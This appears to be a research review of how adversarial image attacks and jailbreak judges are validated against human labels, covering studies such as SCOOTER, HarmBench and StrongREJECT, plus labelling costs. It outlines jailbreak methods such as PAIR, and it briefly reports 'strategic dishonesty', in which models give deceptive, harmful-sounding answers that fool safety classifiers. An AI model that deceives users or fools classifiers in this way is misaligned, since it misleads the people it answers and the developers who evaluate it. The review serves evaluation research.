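A validator can correctly accept an image as valid even though the image no longer shows its original digit. Sinvad produced 100 images of house numbers that the classifier no longer read as "5", and both validators accepted all of them. The workers agreed on 74 of the images and judged 67 of those valid, so the validators were right about most of the 74. But people still saw a "5" in only 9% of the valid images, or about 6. In the other 61, the classifier may have named the new digit correctly. A researcher who treated the validators' approval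 as confirmation would have reported 100 misread fives, when people confirmed only about 6 among the 74 images on which they agreed.

This happens because Sinvad's generative model was trained on the same house-number images as the validators. Any digit it generates will look like a typical house number, which is what the validators accept.

Label preservation was low for most generators on house numbers, averaging 38%. Even DLFuzz, which adds slight noise, kept the label in just 50% of valid images. Some of this loss may come from the original photographs, which are small and often include neighbouring digits. A comparison with unaltered house numbers would show how much.

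The study's percentages also come from a narrow range of cases. Every digit started as a "5" and every photograph as a pizza, so other classes could give different results. Each tool produced only 20 images for ImageNet. If a validator agrees with people on all 20, its true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 86%.

A human check on a random sample of generated images can also miss the generator's mistakes. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a program that alters test images with a language model and a diffusion model and is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Mechanical Turk workers correctly classified 99.7% of a random sample of 300 images, but they judged only 82.7% valid among the images that a classifier got wrong. As with ScoreAG's generated images, the generator's mistakes were concentrated among the classifier's apparent failures, so people should check a sample of those.

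Riccio and Tonella's findings have led some researchers to stop using autoencoder validators. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compared 15 generators without automated validators, because such validators don't check whether labels are preserved. Instead, 364 people judged the images, again with two people per image.

To improve the validators, *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines 13 measures, including autoencoder error and several image-quality metrics, and uses active learning, in which a program chooses which images people label next. The paper cites Riccio and Tonella as finding agreement of "up to" 78%, but 78% was the average.

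### Testing whether people notice an alteration

Fazlija and colleagues developed a separate test, SCOOTER (2025, revised 2026), for claims that people will not notice an attack. They selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs free of watermarks, filters and other visible editing, and tried six attacks on each. SemAdv shifts all the colours in a picture, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolour particular regions. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models. The attacks had to fool a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes.

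In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 346 people, with 50 to 74 for each attack. Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The team had planned for at least 600 people per attack, but simulations based on the first results showed that 50 were enough for stable averages.

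To show that people don't notice an attack, a researcher has to show that real and altered photographs get practically the same ratings. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a study with too few participants or noisy answers can miss a real difference. If it were enough, recruiting fewer people would make an attack more likely to pass as imperceptible. Suppose real photographs score 0.5 points higher than altered ones, with a standard error of 0.4. The difference is not significant (p is about 0.21), yet the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, so the true gap could be more than a full step on the scale.

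Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test instead, which puts the burden of proof on the attack. Let d be the average rating of real photographs minus that of altered ones. The test treats any gap between −0.2 and 0.2 as negligible and examines two hypotheses separately:

d < −0.2 and d > 0.2.

An attack passes only if the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, which is equivalent to rejecting both null hypotheses at the 5% level. In the example above, the interval runs from about −0.16 to 1.16, so the attack would fail. The margin of 0.2 comes from simulated panels of 50 people, whose average rating of real photographs varied by up to about that much.

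| Attack | Success against the classifier | People's rating, real | People's rating, altered | Altered images GPT-4o rated as modified | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 29% | 1,865 |
| SemAdv | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 89% | 1,329 |
| ACA | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 61% | 793 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 89% | 696 |
| cAdv | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 90% | 548 |
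| NCF | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 95% | 147 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. The gaps ranged from 1.1 points for AdvPP, more than five times the margin, to 2.7 for NCF. Failing an equivalence test does not prove that people notice the change, but these gaps are too large to leave much doubt. The p-value for the hypothesis d > 0.2 was 1.000 for all six attacks, so the data were far outside the margin. A seventh attack, designed to fool many classifiers at once, also failed, with a gap of 1.0 point. It fooled the target classifier with only 108 of the 2,966 photographs.

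AdvPP and ACA also made participants less sure about the real photographs, whose ratings fell to 0.59 and 0.72, compared with 0.92 or more in the other experiments. Participants spent longer on each image too. Because the ratings of real photographs differed between experiments, the ratings of altered images alone would not have shown how well people told altered images from real ones.

These results apply to viewers who are looking for signs of editing. The instructions described common kinds of editing, told participants to mark unnatural colours as modified, and offered a place on a leaderboard for correct answers. Casual viewers would probably notice less. NCF and cAdv also produced cruder images here than in the papers that introduced them, possibly because of the target classifier's robustness.

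### Quality metrics as a substitute

Researchers who want to avoid a human study usually report image-quality metrics. One common kind compares two whole collections of images. A neural network turns each picture into a list of features, and the metric compares the average μ and the covariance Σ (how the features vary together) of the real collection r with those of the altered collection a. The squared Fréchet distance is

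‖μᵣ − μₐ‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A smaller distance should mean more realistic images.

In SCOOTER, NCF had by far the smallest distance and AdvPP the largest, but people rated the two in the opposite order. Fazlija and colleagues also combined eight metrics into one score, and NCF again came first. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between this score and people's ratings of the altered images is about −0.55, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. This estimate is rough because there are so few attacks, but it does not support using the combined score in place of people.

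The number of images may be part of the explanation. NCF fooled the classifier with about 2,735 of the 2,966 photographs, so its collection shows almost the same objects as the real one, in different colours. AdvPP succeeded with only 241. A collection that small leaves out most of the 1,000 classes and would differ from the full set even if the images were unaltered. It would be fairer to compare each attack's images with only the originals they came from.

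Another kind of metric avoids this problem by comparing each altered image with its original. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of these against people's ratings of individual images. TOPIQ, which uses a neural network, did best overall. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

Some of these correlations are low because the ratings are noisy. NCF images averaged fewer than two ratings each, and nearly all the ratings were low, so even a perfect metric would correlate weakly. AdvPP images averaged about ten ratings each, so noise does not explain why TOPIQ, the best of the 15 metrics on that set, reached a correlation of only 0.10.

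*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), on fooling vision-language models, still assesses "human imperceptibility" with six metrics that compare altered images with their originals. Five of them were among the 15 metrics in SCOOTER. They may work better for this attack if its changes are subtler than those in SCOOTER, but showing that would require human ratings.

### Vision-language models as raters

A model that accepts both images and text can answer the same question as the human panel. Fazlija and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o instructions based on those for the human participants and had it rate each image separately.

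GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs as real. For four of the attacks, it rated 89% to 95% of the altered images as modified, but it did so for 61% of ACA images and only 29% of AdvPP images. People also found AdvPP the hardest attack to spot, but their average rating of −0.52 leaned towards "modified", while GPT-4o's average of +0.50 leaned towards "real". A researcher who relied on GPT-4o would have concluded that AdvPP usually goes undetected.

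GPT-4o ranked the attacks much better than the distance metrics did. Its average ratings have a rank correlation of about 0.77 with people's, so it can serve as a preliminary screen, as Fazlija and colleagues suggest. When GPT-4o flags nearly all of an attack's images, people will very likely notice them too, because it seldom flags real photographs. But when it passes most of them, the attack still needs to be tested with a human panel.

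Newer models may detect more, but their errors also need measuring. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) shows how to measure some of these errors without people. The study used Gemini 3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4V to check whether small changes to an edited picture, such as a shift in colour saturation, left its content and quality intact. Each model first judged 780 sham images, which showed how often it raised false alarms. The models also judged images that the researchers had deliberately spoiled by blurring them or undoing some or all of the edit.

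The researchers kept the two models with the fewest false alarms, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but requiring both to approve an image added little to the check of whether it still followed the editing instruction. The method works because the researchers know what they did to each image, but it measures recall only for the kinds of damage they introduced. A model that reliably catches blur may still miss the changes that AdvPP makes.

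Whether a model's verdict is correct also depends on the question it was asked. Gemini 3.5 approved every image with altered saturation, which may be right if the question was whether the content survived. SCOOTER's participants, however, had to count unnatural colours as a modification, so a model's approval of the content does not predict whether people will notice a change.

### Which object the picture shows

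SCOOTER measures imperceptibility. Its definition of an adversarial example requires that people still give the image its original label, but participants never had to name the object in a photograph, so the study provides no evidence about the correct class.

The gap matters most for ACA, whose images Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. These images lowered the accuracy of an ordinary classifier that the attack had not targeted from 99% to 27%. More than half of the images that people rated also fooled four other classifiers. ACA may be a powerful attack, but it is also possible that many of its pictures no longer show the original object and that the classifiers are right to change their answers. A panel that named the objects could settle this.

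People also find ImageNet objects hard to name. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compared GPT-4o with trained annotators on nearly 3,000 difficult photographs. GPT-4o was right about 34% of the time when judged by the annotators' first labels. The annotators then saw each photograph again with four suggested answers, shown in random order and without their sources: the first human label, ImageNet's label, and the answers of GPT-4o and another model. GPT-4o was right 55% of the time when judged by the revised labels. In the larger of two groups of photographs, the first human label was completely wrong for 51%. The photographs were a difficult selection, so the error rate for ImageNet as a whole is much lower, but adversarial images are often difficult too.

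People may disagree about whether an image is valid. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a program alters a scene, the written prompt or both, and a model has to locate an object. Human assessors accepted between 60% and 76% of the cases as interpretable, depending on the model under test, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.2. If they could only accept or reject each case, two assessors would have agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Discarding every case they disagreed on, as Riccio and Tonella did, would then remove about 40% of the cases.

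## Language-model judges checked against human labels

The studies that introduced today's jailbreak judges reported that they agreed with human labels around 90% of the time. An audit from March 2026 found accuracy close to chance, including for one of the same judges. Both results can be right, because people labelled very different kinds of responses for the audit than for the original studies.

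### The early validations

The PAIR attack has one language model rewrite a harmful request until another model complies. A judge decides at each step whether to stop or try again. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested six candidate judges on 100 prompt-response pairs. Three experts labelled each pair, with 95% agreement, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

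| Judge | Agreement with the experts | False-positive rate | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 contest | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Keyword rule | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4 came closest to the experts, but the sample had only 100 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for its 88% score runs from about 80% to 93%, so its lead over the keyword rule is uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the same model, missed half of the jailbreaks, so a check of one version against human labels may not hold for the next.

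Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, for their main experiments because they wanted a judge that others could run and considered false alarms worse than misses. The published rates are consistent with a set of 43 jailbreaks and 57 other responses, with Llama Guard missing 20 of the jailbreaks and GPT-4 missing 3.

Llama Guard's false-positive rate was well below 7% during the attack itself. PAIR could send up to 90 prompts for each of 100 requests and stopped at the first flagged response. It recorded no successes against Claude 2, so Llama Guard flagged none of up to 9,000 responses. At a rate of 7%, it would have wrongly flagged many. Claude 2 presumably refused plainly, and plain refusals are much easier to judge than the harmless responses used to measure the 7% rate.

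*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard list of 510 harmful requests and a classifier trained to judge the responses. People labelled about 600 responses, and the classifier matched the majority label on 93.2% of them. GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions matched it on 88.4%, the keyword rule on 69.9% and Llama Guard on 66.9%.

The 93.2% figure probably somewhat overstates the classifier's accuracy. The classifier learned from GPT-4's judgments, and Mazeika and colleagues had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to match the human labels on the same responses used to measure that accuracy. They also tracked the classifier's accuracy on those responses through 15 rounds of training.

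A second classifier, built on a different model, was released for use during attacks, to discourage attackers from optimising against the official judge. On the human-labelled set, the official judge made 41 errors and the second classifier made 51, with 26 errors in common. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only three or four. An attack optimised to fool the second classifier will therefore often fool the official judge too.

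Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured something different. They had found that many supposed jailbreaks produced vague or incoherent answers, so they asked labellers to imagine being a malicious user and rate how much each response would help, from 1 to 5. Five hired labellers rated 1,361 responses. The median rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was the reference for nine automated judges, six of which appear here:

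| Judge | Average bias | Average error, all responses | Average error, responses of some use | Rank correlation across attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's instructions | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
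| StrongREJECT small model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

The published averages imply that people rated about three-quarters of the responses as completely useless, so a judge could do well overall mainly by recognising those. The last three judges did far better than the rest across all responses. On the quarter that people did not rate completely useless, however, even the best judge was off by 0.20, which is most of a step on the five-point scale, and the HarmBench classifier did no better than PAIR's instructions.

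The final column compares how people and judges ranked 17 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The keyword rule tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order from people. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. They tested 37 jailbreaks on a model with no safety training, which answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, and on GPT-4o with ordinary exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals elsewhere tended to produce worse answers. A rule that checks only for refusals can therefore give its highest scores to the attacks that yield the least useful answers.

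### How researchers choose the responses to check

Later studies have mostly repeated this kind of validation, with similar results. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still uses GPT-4 as its judge. In an initial check on 100 responses, GPT-4 matched the majority label of three human annotators 96% of the time. The annotators almost always agreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa was 0.97), which suggests that the responses were easy to judge.

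Random samples give a better estimate of average agreement. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 responses chosen at random from 32,491. They agreed with each other on 93.4%, and three language models agreed with one or the other expert on 88.5% to 97.1%. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that browse the web, reports 90.7% agreement on attack success across 1,584 randomly chosen runs.

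A random sample can still contain few doubtful cases. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a person labelled 250 responses, sampled to favour those the judge had scored close to its threshold. Agreement was 80%, with a kappa of 0.59. The study compared several kinds of image, so the researchers also estimated how each success rate would change if human labels replaced the judge's. The changes ranged from a fall of 3.4 percentage points to a rise of 7.2, and the main rankings stayed the same. These estimates are more informative than overall agreement for comparing conditions, but they depend on one annotator's labels.

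### Four judges on the same responses

A single agreement figure also doesn't show which way a judge errs. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, each labeled by three people. The judges were HarmBench's own classifier and three small open chat models given short written instructions. The success rates in the last column follow from the published precision and recall.

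| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 90% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 77% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 62% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 57% | 3% |

The classifier missed about 7 of the 270 harmful responses and flagged about 52 harmless ones. The two Qwen models were usually right when they flagged a response but missed most of the harmful ones. A study that used Qwen2.5-7B as its judge would report that 8% of the attacks had succeeded, when people found that nearly half had. Multiplying the 8% by the judge's precision would lower an estimate that is already too low, because nearly all the judge's errors are misses.

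The low recall may come partly from the instructions, which Gao did not tune. HarmBench counts a response as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if its code contains errors, and the official classifier's instructions include this rule explicitly. Gao asked more briefly whether the response provided harmful content. A small model could reasonably reject faulty code under that wording and be marked wrong.

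The study has one author, uses one dataset, and tests no frontier model as a judge. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers had used this dataset to refine it. The results show how much judges can disagree about the same responses, but they don't establish that prompted models in general have low recall. Gao also found that a judge's verdict can change even when the harmful content of the response stays the same.

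### An audit of flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests judges on newer models' responses to several attacks. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests to run five attacks on four open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. They labelled 2,370 of the responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. Labels ran from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a label of 3 or higher counted as harmful, whether or not the content would work in practice.

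Four judges then assessed 2,746 of these responses. Human labelers had marked half of them as harmful, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Three of the judges were 51%, 54% and 59% accurate overall. The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58% accurate on those of the largest Gemma model.

Moving a judge's threshold would not have helped much. The AUROC measures how often a judge scores a harmful response higher than a harmless one, with 0.5 being chance. For one judge, JailJudge, it was between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's responses, depending on the attack.

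People read only responses that StrongREJECT's small model had scored above 0.5, because most attack attempts end in a refusal or irrelevant text, and labelling those would have used up the budget. These accuracies therefore apply to an unusual set, and the audit cannot show how many real failures the judges miss across all the responses an attack produces.

The published figures also don't make clear how many flagged responses were harmful. The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is only 22% of the 6,642 total. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls with each step from level 1 to level 5. The top three levels can then hold at most 60% of the responses, so the harmful share cannot be 78% and is probably 22%.

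If so, nearly four in five of the small StrongREJECT model's flags in this sample were false alarms, even though the model had shown almost no bias in its own validation. The labellers counted even partial compliance as harmful, so their standard cannot easily explain the false alarms. This may be the audit's most useful result for anyone who relies on flags from a large attack, although other judges may differ in precision.

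### How one classifier can score both 90% and 45%

A judge can be accurate across an attack's whole output and still do badly on the responses that another judge has flagged. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. Judge A flags 90 of the harmful responses and 45 of the harmless ones. Judge B flags as many of each, so both judges are 94.5% accurate.

Suppose that 38 of B's 45 false alarms are on responses that A also wrongly flagged. If people label only the responses that A flagged, B will be right about 7 of the 45 harmless ones (16%) and might be right about 85 of the 90 harmful ones (94%). On a set with equal numbers of harmless and harmful responses, B's accuracy would be 55%.

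The overlap in this example is large, but the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT model probably do share many errors. The HarmBench classifier was trained on GPT-4's judgments and the StrongREJECT model on GPT-4 Turbo's. About 11,000 of the 15,000 responses used to train the StrongREJECT model came from the HarmBench project.

Other differences between the two studies could also have lowered the classifier's accuracy. Gao's responses came from older models, and the classifier's developers had worked with that dataset. The audit used newer models and one attack that optimises directly against a judge. Separating the effects of these differences from that of the selection would require human labels for some of the unflagged responses.

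Errors in the audit's human labels can explain only part of the drop. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. If 5% of all the labels were wrong, about a fifth of the responses labelled harmful would not be harmful, because harmful responses are rare. Even then, a perfect judge would score about 90% on the balanced set.

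The claim that judges do little better than chance therefore applies to second opinions on flagged responses. Another judge of this kind is unlikely to help a researcher remove false flags. The same judge may be right nearly all the time on the whole output of an attack, which is mostly refusals. But that high accuracy doesn't make a count of successes reliable, since only flagged responses are counted.

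### When the judges agree with one another

Because judges are cheap, researchers might run several and trust the verdicts on which they agree. The audit tested this with a score for agreement. If p is the share of judges that call a response harmful, the score is

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where a term with p or 1 − p equal to zero counts as zero. With four judges, S is 1 when they are unanimous, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly.

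Across the 100 requests, higher agreement among the judges did not reliably go with higher accuracy. On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Three of the judges were each right on between 17% and 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. Rereading the responses where every judge disagreed with the human label would show how many.

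The researchers suggest restricting evaluations to the 41 requests that judges handled best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Part of that rise comes from selection, because they used the same data to pick the requests and measure the improvement. A benchmark limited to easily judged requests would also leave out subtle kinds of harm, such as propaganda that reads like ordinary opinion.

### Disagreement about facts and about the standard

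People also disagree about which text is harmful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) re-examined a dataset for training chatbots and had 400 items labelled a second time as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.50, and about 30% of the items received a different label. The disagreements largely cancelled out in the totals, with 162 items labelled harmful in one round and 170 in the other.

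*Code Red!* (2025) reports much better agreement on 1,000 responses to programming requests. Three researchers rated the harmfulness of each response on a four-level scale, and kappa between pairs of them was 0.91 to 0.95. They had first discussed and extended the definitions and chosen examples. Programming requests may also be easier to label, but the contrast suggests that some disagreement about harm comes from disagreement about what the labels mean.

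Kappa can be low even when annotators mostly agree. For *Membrane* (2026), three annotators rated 100 requests that the researchers had written to be harmless. Kappa was 0.56 when borderline ratings counted as harmful. With a stricter cutoff, almost every rating was "not harmful", and kappa fell towards zero even though the annotators agreed on nearly every request.

Annotators may also agree on the harm but not on its cause. In *ATBench* (2026), graduate students with a background in agent safety classified 50 unsafe runs by AI agents. Two of the students matched the benchmark's final labels for the real-world harm in 88% and 80% of cases, but matched its labels for how the agent had failed in only 70% and 60%.

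A judge's errors therefore fall into two groups. In one, the judge gets a fact wrong, for example by overlooking that a response only translates the request. In the other, the judge and the labellers see the same facts but apply different standards. Jailbreak studies use at least three of these:

1. Under a compliance standard, the attack succeeds if the model tried to do what the attacker asked. HarmBench and the 2026 audit both use this standard, but they draw the line differently. HarmBench excludes vague answers, while the audit accepts incomplete instructions.
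2. A usefulness standard asks how much the response would help the attacker. Souly and colleagues gave their labellers this standard.
3. A standard of real danger asks whether the response gives the attacker something that was otherwise hard to obtain. HarmBench uses this idea only to choose some of its requests.

Suppose a chatbot complies with a request for malicious software but writes a program that does not run. The attack succeeded under the first standard and mostly failed under the other two. A compliance judge and a usefulness judge could disagree about this response and both be correct. Studies that test a judge against labels made for another purpose count such disagreements as mistakes.

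Compliance labels can show that a model's safeguards failed, which is often what a developer wants to know, but they don't show that an attacker gained anything.

### Convincing but false answers

The human and automated standards differ most on responses that sound dangerous but are wrong. Souly and colleagues told their human labellers to look for subtle factual errors, check statements with a web search and deduct points for mistakes. But their automated judge scores a response by how specific and convincing it is, and its instructions recommend the higher score when in doubt. A detailed, confident but false answer could therefore get full marks from the judge and a low score from a careful labeller.

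Such answers may not be accidental. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Panfilov and colleagues (2025) on "strategic dishonesty", in which models respond to harmful requests with deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool safety classifiers. The audit also cites earlier research that found that many alleged jailbreaks were invented or useless in practice, and that judges relied more on malicious wording than on real harmful knowledge.

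If a model behaves this way, a compliance judge may record a serious weakness even though an attacker would get nothing useful. The reported success rate would then overstate the danger. The responses would still matter because they show the model deceiving its user instead of refusing, which a developer may not want either.

Human labels help here only if the labellers can recognise the false parts. Souly and colleagues made this easier by choosing requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. Some of the requests from Mazeika and colleagues are harder to look up, since each comes with a page of background material and asks for something specific to it. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching for answers to each of 20 such requests and found none, but found answers to half of the requests from an older collection.

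When a request calls for specialist knowledge, a labeller without that knowledge can tell whether the model tried to answer but may not know whether the answer is correct. Human labels of usefulness are therefore more reliable for information that is easy to find than for requests where a correct answer would do the most damage.

### More capable judges

Most of the judges in these audits are small or old. A stronger model should make fewer factual mistakes, but it must also apply the right standard. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini 3.1 models, which judged whether an AI agent had revealed private information or left out something the task required. Even careful annotators disagree about how much an agent may leave out. When the judges' instructions included human annotations of other responses to the same scenario, agreement rose between every pair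 of judges, and their verdicts came closer to the checked human labels.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 with human annotators on 392 HarmBench conversations. Both groups received long written definitions of several kinds of harm. The three models agreed unanimously more often than three people did. The researchers then examined all 91 cases in which the model majority and the human majority disagreed about the user's intent.

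The researchers attributed the pattern to the annotators, who had sometimes assigned a conversation only one category when the instructions allowed several. For example, an annotator might label a financial crime as financial harm but not as non-violent crime. If the researchers are right, treating the human labels as the truth would have penalized the models for following the instructions. But they had also designed the method, and the 2026 audit found that unanimity among models is weak evidence of correctness.

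A judge cannot be expected to agree perfectly with people who disagree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour without attacking them, found that its judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 88.9%. The gap is too small to measure with 90 comparisons between people. The judge may be about as good as another human annotator on this kind of material.

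None of these three results covers flagged responses from a long attack, where the older judges did worst. A model that can follow a detailed definition may still make the same mistakes as the judge that flagged the responses. To test this, people would have to label flagged and unflagged responses from the same attack, without seeing any judge's verdict, and compare the new model's accuracy on the two groups.

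## What human labelling costs in practice

Many studies of adversarial examples have people label only a sample, because labelling everything would cost too much. A rough formula for the cost of a whole study is

cost = N × k × t × w × (1 + s) × (1 + f) + F.

Here N is the number of items, k the number of labels per item, t the time each label takes and w the hourly wage. The term s is the pay for time that produces no labels, such as reading instructions or failing an entry test, as a share of the pay for labelling. The platform's fee is f, and F is the cost of work that doesn't grow with the number of labels, such as choosing images and training the labellers.

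### The cost of one study

Fazlija and colleagues give enough detail about SCOOTER to fill in most of this formula. They estimate that testing one attack costs about £215 ($293), which pays for 50 people to each rate 50 real and 50 altered photographs, or 5,000 ratings in total. The session should take about 18 minutes, so at £9 an hour each person who finishes receives £2.70.

The breakdown below is a reconstruction that assumes people fail the entry tests as often as they did in the second of the six experiments. It also includes the platform fee, which Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists as a third of participants' pay for academics and about 43% for companies.

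| Part of the cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rating 5,000 photographs at 6.8 seconds each | £85 |
| Rest of the 18 minutes (instructions, tests, attention checks) | £50 |
| Pay for people who fail a test | £17 |
| Platform fee | £51 |
| Total | £203 |

Tax on the fee and payments to people who had technical problems could explain why the published figure is slightly higher. Only about 40% of the £215 pays for time spent rating photographs.

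Fazlija and colleagues invited 599 people across the six experiments and obtained 346 usable sets of ratings. Some of the others left or had technical problems, and the rest failed a test. The first test checked for colour blindness, because most of the attacks change colours. Many people who had reported normal colour vision failed it, often without ever choosing the option "I don't see a digit", which suggests that they weren't paying attention.

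These failures cost little because most of them happened early. Someone who failed the colour test received £0.10 for 30 seconds, and someone who failed the comprehension test received £0.90 for six minutes. People who failed the attention checks during the main task received £1.73. If all of them had received the full £2.70, each study would have cost about £60 more.

Subtle alterations also take longer to judge. Participants needed 18 or 19 minutes on average for four of the attacks, but about 23 minutes for AdvPP and ACA. For those two attacks, the fixed payment of £2.70 came to only about £7 an hour, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest paying £3.00 to £3.30 in such cases.

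Researchers could save money by paying as little as Prolific's minimum of £6 an hour, but they might get a different panel. Prolific cites 2025 research that found that low pay attracts a narrower range of participants. In that research, the practical minimum was about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for studies of 30 minutes. Prolific benefits from higher pay because it earns a percentage of what participants receive, but a narrow panel is still a problem when the standard is what people in general see.

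### Comparing people with a model

Fazlija and colleagues calculated that a rating from GPT-4o costs $0.001655, or $4.90 for all 2,966 photographs if an attack succeeded on every one. The human study costs 60 times that total. A single human rating costs $0.059, about 35 times as much as one from GPT-4o.

The totals cover different amounts of rating. GPT-4o would rate each of the 2,966 altered photographs once for $4.90, while the human panel gives altered photographs only 2,500 ratings, less than one each. The panel's ratings are enough to estimate how well an attack works on average, but not to judge each picture. Five human ratings for every altered photograph would cost about $870, or 177 times as much as GPT-4o. But the $4.90 excludes the real photographs used for comparison, and rating those too would double it.

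Neither figure includes the researchers' own work. Fazlija and colleagues used existing labels and the target classifier's predictions to narrow 50,000 photographs to 4,951, then inspected those by hand. They had to crop, replace or drop photographs in more than half of the 1,000 object classes. A study that used only GPT-4o would need the same preparation.

The GPT-4o price dates from June 2025 and covers 650 input tokens at $2.50 per million and 3 output tokens at $10 per million, where a token is a small unit of text or image data. A researcher can update the comparison by using a current model's token prices. The length of the answer may matter more than the price per token, because many models in 2026 write out their reasoning before they answer. At GPT-4o's prices, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the cost of a rating to about $0.012, and a human rating would then cost only five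 times as much.

Researchers who use a commercial model as a judge also risk having their accounts suspended. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left proprietary models out of its study partly because submitting harmful requests for judgement often led to suspensions.

### Why adversarial items need more labels

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) reports that labellers disagreed 26 times as often about adversarial texts (10.2%) as about ordinary ones (0.39%). They were judging whether the continuation of a story included an injury, for a project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The labellers were contractors recruited through two online platforms and a Facebook advertisement, and staff sometimes helped. Nobody told them where a text came from.

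Disagreements are expensive if senior staff have to settle them. Suppose two contractors both label every text in a set of 1,000, and a staff member settles each dispute at ten times the price of a contractor's label. A set of ordinary texts would cost as much as 2,039 contractor labels, and a set of adversarial texts as much as 3,020, or about 50% more.

One way to save money is to ask a third person only when the first two disagree, since a third vote can't change the majority verdict when they agree. If the first two disagree on 10% of items, this takes about 2.1 labels per item instead of 3. It is slower, because the third labeller can't start until the first two have finished.

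Redwood Research had 89% of the texts in its training set labelled by only one person each, and checked a subset. That may be good enough for training, where a few wrong labels do limited harm, but it is riskier for measuring a rare failure, because a few mistakes could outnumber the real failures.

### When search multiplies the items

*A Coin Flip for Safety* cut a list of 400 harmful requests to 100 and tested only five attacks to limit the cost of labelling, because every additional attack needs labels for every model. Labelling also takes time. The models were among the best of their kind when people labelled the responses, but developers had released newer ones before the paper appeared.

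The Best-of-N attack alone can produce a million responses from each model, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. If reading and labelling a response takes one minute, each label costs about 27 cents at $12 an hour plus Prolific's academic fee, not counting any screening or training.

| Task | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label every response once | 1,000,000 | $267,000 |
| Label every response three times | 3,000,000 | $800,000 |
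| Label only the 6,642 flagged responses in the audit | 6,642 | $1,800 |

Labelling every response once would take a single person about nine years of full-time work, and the audit covered four models and five attacks.

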